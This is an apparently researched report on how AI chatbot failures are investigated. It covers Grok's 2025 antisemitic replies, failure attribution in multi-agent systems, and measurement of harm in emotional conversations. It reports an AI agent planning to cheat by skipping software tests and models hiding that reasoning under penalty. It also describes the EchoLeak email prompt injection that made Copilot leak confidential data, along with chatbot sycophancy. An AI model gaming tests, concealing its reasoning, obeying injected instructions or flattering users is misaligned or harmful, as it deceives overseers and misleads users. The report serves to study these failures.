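Musk offered several other explanations. He said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and, according to PC Gamer, blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. On 12 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. These explanations point to different remedies, but they could all be partly right. The failure might require a combination of a model that has learned from extremist text, an instruction to match the user's tone and a hateful post. Manipulation by users does not explain every case, because Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

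*No, Grok, No*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz written before xAI gave its explanation, doubted that the published "politically incorrect" line could have had such a large effect. Mowshowitz based this on his experience with other chatbots and did not test it. He thought additional training was a more likely cause, perhaps helped by a larger change to the instructions that had removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results. He also mentioned reports that Grok behaved normally in private chats. If the private and public versions used the same model, this suggests the cause was in the public version's instructions or software. But much of the public evidence was screenshots that people had selected for shock value, and these could have left out hidden instructions from the user.

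The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a later, more systematic test by *New York Times* reporters. They put 41 political questions to Grok through its developer interface, using instructions from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the instructions from May but named the left under those from 6 July. By 11 July, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on social issues. A business version without xAI's political instructions gave more neutral answers.

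The results support xAI's claim that a few lines can change Grok's behaviour considerably. They do not confirm its account of 7 July, because the reporters asked survey questions and did not recreate the hostile threads or the faulty code. They also make it harder to dismiss the deliberate instructions as a minor factor.

xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions. Publishing them had already been a remedy in May, but it helps only if the published text is what the software actually sends to the model. By 15 July xAI was explaining two more faults, in the new Grok 4 model. Asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, so publicity about the first failure had helped to cause another. Asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or the company had said. Willison (2025) reported that xAI changed the instructions again,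 this time to require independent analysis. On the same day, according to The Decoder, the company restored a version that allowed "politically incorrect" answers.

### How far to trust the explanations

A company's explanation of a failure is more credible when its engineers can make the failure appear and disappear by changing one thing. Anthropic did this for the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5. Removing an instruction and retesting the model, called ablation, gives similar evidence about that instruction, provided that the test resembles real use. A rollback is weaker evidence, so OpenAI was right to be cautious.

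Outsiders can rarely repeat these tests. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material. They want developers to keep records of what a system did and how it was built, and to give investigators access on request. For the GPT-4o update, an investigator would need the reward weights and the intermediate versions of the model. For Grok, the most useful evidence would be the full instructions the software sent on 7 and 8 July and the record of who approved the code.

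Companies also have reasons to blame a narrow cause they have already fixed. Explanations such as "deprecated code" and an "unauthorized modification" draw attention away from managers' decisions. They may still be true, but an investigator would want to know why the review and monitoring promised in May had not prevented the July failure or ended it sooner. Admissions that embarrass the company, such as OpenAI's statement that it overruled its testers, deserve somewhat more trust. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand, but this is harder to assess because only Anthropic has the records that could confirm it.

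These cases are also a poor sample of chatbot failures. People notice sudden changes and share strange answers, so a chatbot that repeats a Nazi slogan is more likely to become public than one that gives a plausible but wrong dose of medicine. Suppose a chatbot has 20 conspicuous failures and 80 subtle ones, and that half of the conspicuous failures become public but only one in 20 of the subtle ones. The public would learn of ten conspicuous failures and four subtle ones, and might conclude that most failures are conspicuous when only a fifth are.

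This selection may exaggerate how often recent changes cause failures. If ChatGPT had been equally sycophantic since its launch, there would have been no better version for users to compare it with or for OpenAI to restore. Counting postmortems would not show which company is least reliable, because companies that hide failures don't publish postmortems about them. Requiring companies to report failures could make the sample less selective, but only for failures that somebody detects.

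### Where each failure appeared, began and ended

The table places the five episodes on the four levels of evaluation. It lists launch rules and staff reviews as organisational controls because they belong to none of the levels. People noticed every failure at Level 1, mostly by reading bad answers. None of the companies reported measuring how the answers affected users' beliefs, actions or lives, so harm at Levels 3 and 4 could have occurred without appearing in the table.

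| Failure | Seen | Caused | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Level 1: flattering answers | Level 1: training, probably including ratings collected at Level 2 | Level 1: new instructions, then rollback. Organisation: power to block launches |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Level 1: poor or corrupted answers | Level 1: serving software | Level 1: corrected routing, rollbacks and evaluations of live systems |
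| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Level 1: forgetful or weaker work. Level 2: usage limits reached sooner | Level 1: default effort, deleted reasoning and an instruction | Level 1: reversal of all three changes. Level 2: notices about effort, which most users did not act on |
| Grok, May 2025 | Level 1: irrelevant political replies | Level 1: an inserted instruction. Organisation: a review that somebody bypassed | Level 1: restored instructions. Organisation: stricter review and monitoring |
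| Grok, July 2025 | Level 1: antisemitic replies | Level 1: instructions and surrounding code, possibly also the model. Level 2: hostile posts | Level 1: removal of the old code and a block on hate speech. Level 2: suspension of text replies |

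## 2025 to 2026: finding the faulty step in systems with many components

The companies' engineers mostly looked for a recent change that had made a working product worse. Other faults have been present since launch and affect only some questions, so there is no change to look for. Engineers find these faults by reading the execution record of a failed run to find the step where it went wrong. This is difficult when an assistant searches, plans, uses tools and checks its own draft, because each step depends on the previous step's output.

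### How an early error reaches the answer

Suppose the charity has rebuilt its pregnancy chatbot as a chain of seven steps. A woman writes in Hindi that she is seven months pregnant, has had a severe headache since yesterday and has blurred vision. The execution record looks like this:

| Step | Component | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Translation | "Seven months pregnant. Severe headache since yesterday, blurred vision." |
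| 2 | Search | Query: "headache in pregnancy". Result: a page on ordinary headaches |
| 3 | Summary | "Headaches are common in pregnancy. Rest and fluids usually help." |
| 4 | Planning | "Routine question. No need to alert a nurse." |
| 5 | Tool use | Next check-up: Thursday |
| 6 | Writing | "Rest, drink water and mention the headache at your check-up on Thursday." |
| 7 | Checking | "The retrieved page supports this answer." Message sent |

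The woman got dangerous advice at step 7, but the error happened at step 2, when the search query left out her blurred vision. The search did not return the charity's page on danger signs. Each later step was reasonable given what it received. The final check passed because it compared the draft with the retrieved page, not with the woman's message.

Nothing in this record is marked as an error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for systems in which several model-driven programs (agents) share a task, found that most failures were likewise silent. *EAIR* (2026) examined 100 records from such systems and found a recurring pattern in which one agent is wrong or unsure, the handoff hides this, and the next agent passes the claim on as established fact. In the woman's case, a general remark about headaches became a decision that her question was routine.

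Engineers can also blame a late step for a failure that started elsewhere. In one planted fault described in *TRACE* (2026), an agent uses an outdated file that allows invoices under $50,000 to go through the standard payment process, although the correct limit is $25,000. A user then asks the agent to pay a $45,000 invoice, which should go to the procurement department. The agent is expected to use the standard process and ignore two later signs that the invoice still needs an approval. An engineer who read only the last steps might try to make the model check approvals more carefully instead of correcting the limit in the file.

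### Reading and counting failed runs

El Filali and Bedar (2026) say in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the most important activity in evaluation is reading records by hand to build a list of failure modes. The charity's engineers would start with a random sample of failed runs, because complaints would over-represent conspicuous failures. For each run, they would write a plain sentence describing the first error that mattered. They would group similar sentences into failure modes and count them only after describing every run.

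Suppose they read 100 failed runs. In 38, the search query omitted a symptom; in 24, the summary dropped a warning that was on the page; in 17, the planning step failed to alert a nurse; and in 12, the translation was wrong. In the remaining nine, the chatbot's answer was acceptable and the test's expected answer was wrong. These nine are worth counting because, as El Filali and Bedar warn, a failure may come from an ambiguous task or broken test software.

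The engineers should also read some successful runs before they rewrite the search. In *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) recommend comparing healthy and failing records side by side. If the query also omitted a symptom in 35 of 100 successful runs, the omission would explain few of the failures, even though it was the most common label.

Engineers label the first error because later ones often follow from it, but the first error may be harmless, and the critical one may come later. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts mark every error in 148 records and found 841, nearly six per record. About 44% of the errors in generating output, such as bad formatting, had a low impact. In *TrajErrBench*, a collection of 486 failed runs introduced in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the critical error often occurs in the middle of the run or later.

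### Rerunning with one component corrected

A count shows which errors are common in failed runs, but not whether correcting one would have changed the answer. To test that, engineers keep the record up to the suspect step, correct that step's output and rerun the later steps. In the woman's case, they would keep the translation, replace the page on ordinary headaches with the one on danger signs, and rerun steps 3 to 7. Any live tools should return stored responses, or the rerun might book a real appointment.

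*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a way to test a correction at a single decision. The method holds the earlier steps fixed, edits only what the model can see at that decision, and compares several outputs with the edit to several without it. According to the paper, this is better than repeating the whole task, which costs more and may turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the correction.

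Engineers need to run each version several times because the same input can produce different outputs. Suppose they rerun steps 3 to 7 with the original page 20 times, and the chatbot fails 12 times. One good answer after a correction would be weak evidence that the correction worked, because the chatbot had a 40% chance of giving a good answer without it. So they also run the corrected version 20 times, and it fails three times. If the correction made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 100 such comparisons.

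This is good evidence that the missing page contributed to the failure. Three corrected runs still failed, perhaps because the summary sometimes drops warnings, so the missing page was not the only cause. It may not be the best thing to fix either, since showing the planning step the woman's original message might work just as well and be easier. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it makes the failed run succeed, notes that an effective correction need not be at the earliest cause.

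A component may be faulty even if correcting it alone doesn't change the answer. If the search missed the right page and the summary would have dropped the page's warning anyway, the answer would stay wrong until the engineers corrected both.

The correction can also be better than a real fix would produce. An engineer who knows the answer can pick the right page, but a better search query might still not find it. If the engineer rewrites the summary to include "go to hospital now", the later steps need only copy it. A real change to the search might get this woman the right advice but falsely alarm many people with ordinary headaches. The charity should test the change it intends to release on other stored questions, including those the chatbot already answers well.

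### Using language models to find the fault

Reading records is slow. For a dataset called Who&When, three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In 2025, several groups tested how much of this work language models could do.

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) names 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) describes how researchers developed it by closely analysing 150 records. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) suggests checking the instructions given to each agent for the first group, the handoffs between agents for the second, and the criteria for accepting the result for the third.

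A language model then labelled more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. With these labels, researchers can count failures on a scale that human readers could not manage, but the counts include the model's mistakes. *EAIR* drew its 100 records from this collection and did not treat the existing labels as correct answers.

Who&When tests whether a model can find the agent and step responsible for a failure, whereas MAST classifies failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe Who&When in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and collected its 184 runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting that step, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the answer. This definition is more generous than a real rerun, in which the later steps could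 go wrong again.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the mistake in each log in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The table averages their results for automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct final answer available to the model.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
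|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's headline results of 53.5% and 14.2% therefore come from different methods. The first is well above chance, but the second is barely above it. Reading the whole log at once found the faulty step less often than guessing would. On the hand-built systems, whose logs ran to as many as 130 steps, combining the two methods raised step accuracy to 12.3% but used nearly nine times as much text as reading the whole log once.

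The labels were more useful when counted across many failures. In the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A team could use such counts to decide which component to examine first, though it should check a sample by hand in case the model tends to pick the same agent.

TRAIL set a harder task, in which a model had to find every error and name its type. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for 18% of errors in web research tasks and 5% in programming tasks, or about 11% overall. It located 55% of the errors in the research tasks but often failed to name their type correctly. The length of the records added to the difficulty, as the research records averaged about 287,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process the full programming records.

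### Progress and measurement problems in 2026

Those results are out of date because both the models and the methods have changed. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert the text into numbers, then calculates how anomalous each step is compared with the steps around it. It reports significantly better results on Who&When than earlier methods based on language models, using far fewer resources. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) models how errors spread between agents, and reported the best step accuracy of the methods it compared on both parts of Who&When. But every method was still markedly worse at identifying the faulty step than at identifying the faulty agent, and *ReplayRCA*, published the same month, described the reported step accuracies on Who&When as still low.

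Better records may help as much as better methods. *ReplayRCA* reports that full execution records and reproducible environments improve attribution, citing the benchmark TraceElephant from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). A charity that stores only the woman's question and the final answer leaves any investigator little evidence for tracing the failure.

It has also become clearer that progress is hard to measure. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the makers of Who&When Pro inserted a single error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that failed as a result, which gave them 12,326 failed runs. The cause of each failure is therefore known without relying on human opinion, but an inserted error may look different from one that an agent would make.

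*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that help to predict the right label. It also found that a simple program that read each turn in isolation tied with GPT-4.1 on AFTraj, a dataset that mixes inserted and natural errors. The program did better on inserted errors and worse on natural ones, so a different mix would have put one of them ahead. The results on natural errors matter more to an engineer with a real product.

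Natural errors need human labels, and people do not always agree on them. In *TrajErrBench*, three annotators labelled each run. Their agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for customer service tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Some disagreement may reflect failures with more than one cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore accepts several failure-inducing steps in one run, which fits the idea of contributing causes better than a single correct answer.

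Automatic attribution is good enough to suggest where to start reading, but a team should rerun the suspect step before acting on the attribution. *MAESTRO* found that judge models could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same information and definitions.

### Causes beyond the faulty step

Finding the faulty step does not explain why it went wrong. The search query might have omitted blurred vision because of a badly written instruction, a limit on query length or a mistake by the model. Ezell and colleagues draw on human factors methods from accident investigation to sort such explanations into three kinds. System factors are built into the product and stay the same between uses. Contextual factors belong to a particular task, its tools or its information. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues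 use the term without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

Each explanation needs different records:

| Kind of cause | Possible explanation for the woman's case | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The software cuts every query to three words | Instructions, logs of each software component, history of changes |
| Contextual factor | The search index was out of date that day | The user's message, retrieved pages, tool versions and error messages |
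| Cognitive error | The model had both symptoms in its input but used only one | The model's full input, written reasoning, outputs and actions |

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was software that did not filter out the malicious instructions or block the disclosure, and the contextual factor was the attacker's email.

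The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These explanations suggest different training, but the public information isn't enough to tell which is right. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after Microsoft fixed the weakness.

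Ezell and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a model's reward signal in training is part of the system but also expresses the goal of a task. They recommend using whichever category helps find a remedy. That works for one investigation, but it makes totals across investigations unreliable, because two investigators could file the same cause under different headings. A regulator who wanted to compare companies would need stricter rules.

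Cognitive errors also need care because they are closest to the harm and arise from the other two kinds of cause. In the woman's case, an investigator who stopped at "the model misunderstood the question" would not learn why the software did not pass her original message to the planning step.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is sometimes a valuable clue to why a failure happened, though it can look like a direct explanation. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's written reasoning revealed its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. An investigator who saw only the finished code would have had to infer the plan.

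But written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and training can make the mismatch worse. The same OpenAI research found that strongly penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong, especially if the developer has trained the model on how its reasoning should look.

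Engineers can treat the stated reason as a hypothesis and test it with a rerun. Suppose the planning step had output, "The page describes headaches as normal, so there is no need to alert a nurse." They could replace the page with the one on danger signs. If the model now usually alerts a nurse, the page mattered, as stated. If it still doesn't and gives another reason, something else is probably preventing the alert, such as an instruction to minimize calls to nurses.

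Written reasoning can also directly affect later steps, because they often receive it as input. When the Claude Code bug of March 2026 deleted the model's earlier reasoning, the model became forgetful and repetitive. Engineers can test this influence by editing one sentence of the reasoning and rerunning the steps that follow. If the result changes, later steps depended on that sentence, but it still may not accurately describe how the model reached its earlier decision.

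### After the message arrives

Even a complete execution record covers only what happens inside the product. Suppose the corrected chatbot tells the woman in Hindi to go to hospital now, and she replies, "OK, thank you." She may have understood that she is in danger, or she may be ending the conversation politely. If she doesn't reply, she may be on her way to hospital or may have put the phone down without reading the message. A question from her the next morning would suggest that she had not gone, but many users never write again.

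The charity could find out by having a nurse phone her or, with her permission, by matching the conversation to the hospital's register. More reruns would not help, because they show only what the chatbot would have sent.

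## 2025 to 2026: measuring and reducing harm in emotional conversations

When a chatbot reinforces somebody's distress, delusion or dependence, the harm may build up over weeks while each answer looks kind and sensible. This makes it harder to spot than a danger sign missed by a pregnancy chatbot, which a doctor can find by reading one answer. For example, a lonely man might tell a chatbot every night that his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot's agreement is at Level 1, his lengthening conversations are at Level 2, his growing certainty is at Level 3 and the loss of his job is at Level 4. He might have become just as certain without a chatbot, so nobody can tell from the conversations alone whether it caused the harm.

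### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In spring 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of such effects, an analysis of ordinary use and a randomised trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to label more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.

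The researchers focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Anyone among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any day joined the group and stayed in it. Most of the roughly 6,000 people analysed rarely or never triggered most of the labels. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would have hidden.

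OpenAI also received 4,076 survey replies. The researchers could match about 400 of them to labelled conversations. In this group, people who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support more often. This suggests the labels measured something real, although only volunteers answered.

Over three months, most heavy users' emotional cues stayed level or declined, while a small group's increased. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or something in the users' lives explained the increase. A bereavement, for example, could make someone sadder and more talkative.

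### What the trial randomised

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions: text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional personality. They also randomly assigned each participant a daily task, either to discuss a personal topic, to discuss a practical one or to talk about anything. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

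By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. All of them used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to use it, so long conversations may have replaced time with friends, or people with fewer friends may have wanted longer conversations. Randomly assigning some participants a daily time limit would help distinguish these explanations.

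The effect of voice is also less clear than it first appeared. Phang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after controlling for time spent. That adjustment weakens the benefit of random assignment, because the assigned version could affect how long people talked. If an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking, voice and text users with equal minutes are different kinds of people. In October, Fang, Liu and colleagues revised their paper on the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), and reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had worse outcomes.

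A small effect remains possible. Each of the nine combinations had only about 109 people, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently from those who stayed. The researchers also did not measure dependence or problematic use until the end of week one, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

### How OpenAI counted dangerous conversations

Emotional cues are common and mostly harmless, so in October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for three rarer and more worrying categories. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that staff wrote a detailed guide to each category, covering its signs and good and bad answers, and that outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider work, for example by writing ideal answers or rating ChatGPT's. OpenAI then retrained GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model.

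| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Claimed fall in bad answers in live use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people a week. The categories overlap, so adding the shares would count some people twice. The shares also don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill, since people may turn to it because they are already unwell.

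A "bad answer" here means one that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guides. Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement would arise by chance. If two clinicians each called half the answers undesirable at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and 74% agreement would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each called only a fifth undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and 74% would be a much weaker result.

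The claimed reductions are also hard to interpret without starting rates. A 65% fall could take bad answers from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The last two columns use different baselines. The live figures compare the new model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

The improvement was much larger on OpenAI's automated tests. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% for mental health and from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so they may miss weaknesses that the new model introduced. The clinicians' ratings are more convincing because they do not depend on an automated grader, although OpenAI organised them and they also covered deliberately difficult conversations. All these figures describe the models'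 answers, and OpenAI did not report whether users became less distressed or sought help.

### Why most alarms can be false

Because these conversations are so rare, even an accurate detector would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of users who show signs of suicidal planning, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. OpenAI has not published such figures for its own detector. With one million users and a true share of 0.15%, the results would be:

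| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| No such signs | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags are correct, or about one in eight. A novelist writing a sad scene or a student writing an essay on suicide prevention might trigger a false one.

The same problem makes it hard to estimate how many people are at risk. Counting flags would give 1.14%, nearly eight times the true share. An analyst who knew the detector's error rates could correct for this, but even a tiny mistake in those rates would distort the estimate. If the specificity were actually 98.9% and the analyst assumed 99%, the corrected estimate would be 0.26% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI warns that its own estimates may change materially as its methods develop.

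A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. About 1,280 real cases and 500 false ones would remain, so roughly seven flags in ten would be right. But missed cases would rise from 75 to about 220. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both might well misclassify the novelist.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. Showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it is a small nuisance, while sending the police to their homes could do serious harm.

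### Experiments on agreement

An experiment that gives some people agreement and others criticism can show whether a chatbot's answers affect users, while a count of worrying conversations cannot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom readers had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

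Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight exchanges with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

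| Experiment | Effect of approval on feeling right | Effect of approval on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic of the three tests, in which people discussed their own conflicts. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving answers, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. This result was exploratory, but a written apology is closer to behaviour than a rating is.

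None of the experiments had a neutral group, so the one-point gap in the live chats could mean that approval made people more certain, that criticism made them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took supposedly neutral answers as approval. The experiments also measured outcomes right after a single conversation, so they do not show whether anyone repaired the relationship, or what months of agreement would do to somebody with delusions.

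Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9% to 15% better and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot. This fits the suspicion that training on users' ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people in 2025.

Two simple remedies did not help. Answers in a neutral, machine-like tone affected people's judgments about as much as answers in a warm, human-like one. People trusted an answer less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

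### Training a chatbot to sound warm

In a second study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, researchers retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original version (University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, 2026). Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), who carried out the study, report that the warmer models were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. "Up to" refers to the worst result, so a typical loss would be smaller.

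The project page for *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models identify this as a hoax, but a warmer one might call the idea interesting and discuss how coughing could help. A frightened person might then cough instead of calling an ambulance.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting answers in a warmer style. These call for reassurance and informal language, but also for rewrites that "preserve all factual details". The loss of accuracy therefore seems to have been a side effect of learning the style.

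This is compatible with the *Science* experiments, in which tone made no measurable difference to people's judgments, because Cheng and colleagues changed the tone of an answer while keeping its verdict the same. In the *Nature* study, training for a warm tone also changed the content of the models' answers. Telling someone kindly that they were wrong may be harmless, but training a model to be kind may stop it from giving that verdict.

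The *Nature* study measured the models' answers but not how those answers affected users. A company's models could also lose less accuracy than the researchers' models did if the company added more accuracy checks during training. It would still need to test factual accuracy after any change meant only to make a chatbot sound kinder.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Longer conversations carry more risk partly because they contain more answers. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1% after one exchange and 63% after 100, even though the safeguard is no weaker. To show that a safeguard weakens during a conversation, evaluators have to compare the rate of harmful answers early and late in it.

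There are several reasons to expect chatbots to become less reliable as conversations get longer. A model receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, up to a limit, and has to pick out what matters. A 200-word safety instruction is most of the input at the start but only 0.5% of it after 40,000 words. The input also includes the model's past answers, so a chatbot that has agreed with a user 50 times has 50 examples of agreement to continue from. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* describes the loss of accuracy as the input grows, known as context rot, and the gradual drift away from instructions.

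Some products also summarise older messages to save space. If the summary records that a man likes the chatbot to believe him but omits that he stopped sleeping last week, the model loses the fact that should have made it cautious.

Risk can also be spread across messages that each look harmless. A question about the side effects of a medicine is ordinary, unless the same person wrote two days earlier that life was not worth living. Even an accurate filter would miss the connection if it read one message at a time.

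Anthropic's researchers found in 2026 that even leading models missed a subtly dangerous action up to 30 times more often when it came near the end of a long interaction, according to Straight Arrow. Chatbots can also fail in shorter conversations. Straight Arrow cites a study in which they failed 88% of the time with simulated users who showed symptoms of mental illness, after an average of about nine exchanges. That figure depends on a strict definition of failure, which included promises such as "I'll always be here."

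OpenAI said in October 2025 that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it introduced another safeguard, called safety summaries (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. In the medicine example, the note would let ChatGPT connect the two messages.

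OpenAI reports that its May updates improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. A false note could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent question as suspicious, and the user might not know why. OpenAI checked for side effects in ordinary conversations and found no meaningful user preference between answers with and without the notes.

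### Comparing the controls

The table lists these safeguards alongside others that companies have introduced. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves and covers only the chatbot's answers.

| Control | Where it acts | Evidence of effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Level 1 | Better answers in company tests and clinicians' ratings | More false answers in a test of facts |
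| Safety summaries | Level 1 | Better answers in long test conversations | Some inaccurate notes about sensitive matters |
| Routing to another model | Level 1 | OpenAI gives no separate result | Sudden change of manner; complaints |
| Break reminders | Level 2 | OpenAI gives no separate result | May interrupt a conversation that is helping |
| Limits for under-18s | Level 2 | Reports of users leaving, but no measure of harm | Users may move to less safe products |
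| Referral to people | Level 3 | ChatGPT directs users to help more reliably; no data on whether they seek it | Unneeded referrals |

The evidence is strongest for retraining, but after the October 2025 update, the rate of false answers on a set of about 4,000 factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. The rise is small but probably too large to be chance. OpenAI does not say what else changed in the update, so the rise may have nothing to do with the training on emotional conversations.

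Routing is quicker to introduce because it uses an existing model. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced in early September that OpenAI would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Later that month, some users of GPT-4o objected strongly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system chose a model for each message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

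People who think of a particular model as a friend may feel that such a switch leaves them confiding in a stranger. Withdrawing the model could be worse. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when a model's voice or personality changed, though only a minority of either group called ChatGPT a friend. But the people most attached to a model are also those its withdrawal is meant to protect, so a company should check how they are doing after the change instead of relying on average satisfaction. Gradual withdrawal with advance notice might be easier on them, and a company could test this by randomly varying the notice period.

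The effect of age limits is similarly hard to measure. Character.ai, a service on which people chat with invented characters, told CNN in March 2026 that its new service for under-18s does not allow open-ended conversations. Straight Arrow relays a report that safety changes had made the company's chatbots less compelling and that users were leaving. Character.ai's usage records would look the same whether teenagers who left spent the time with friends, which could be good news, or moved to one of the many small chatbot products with fewer safeguards.

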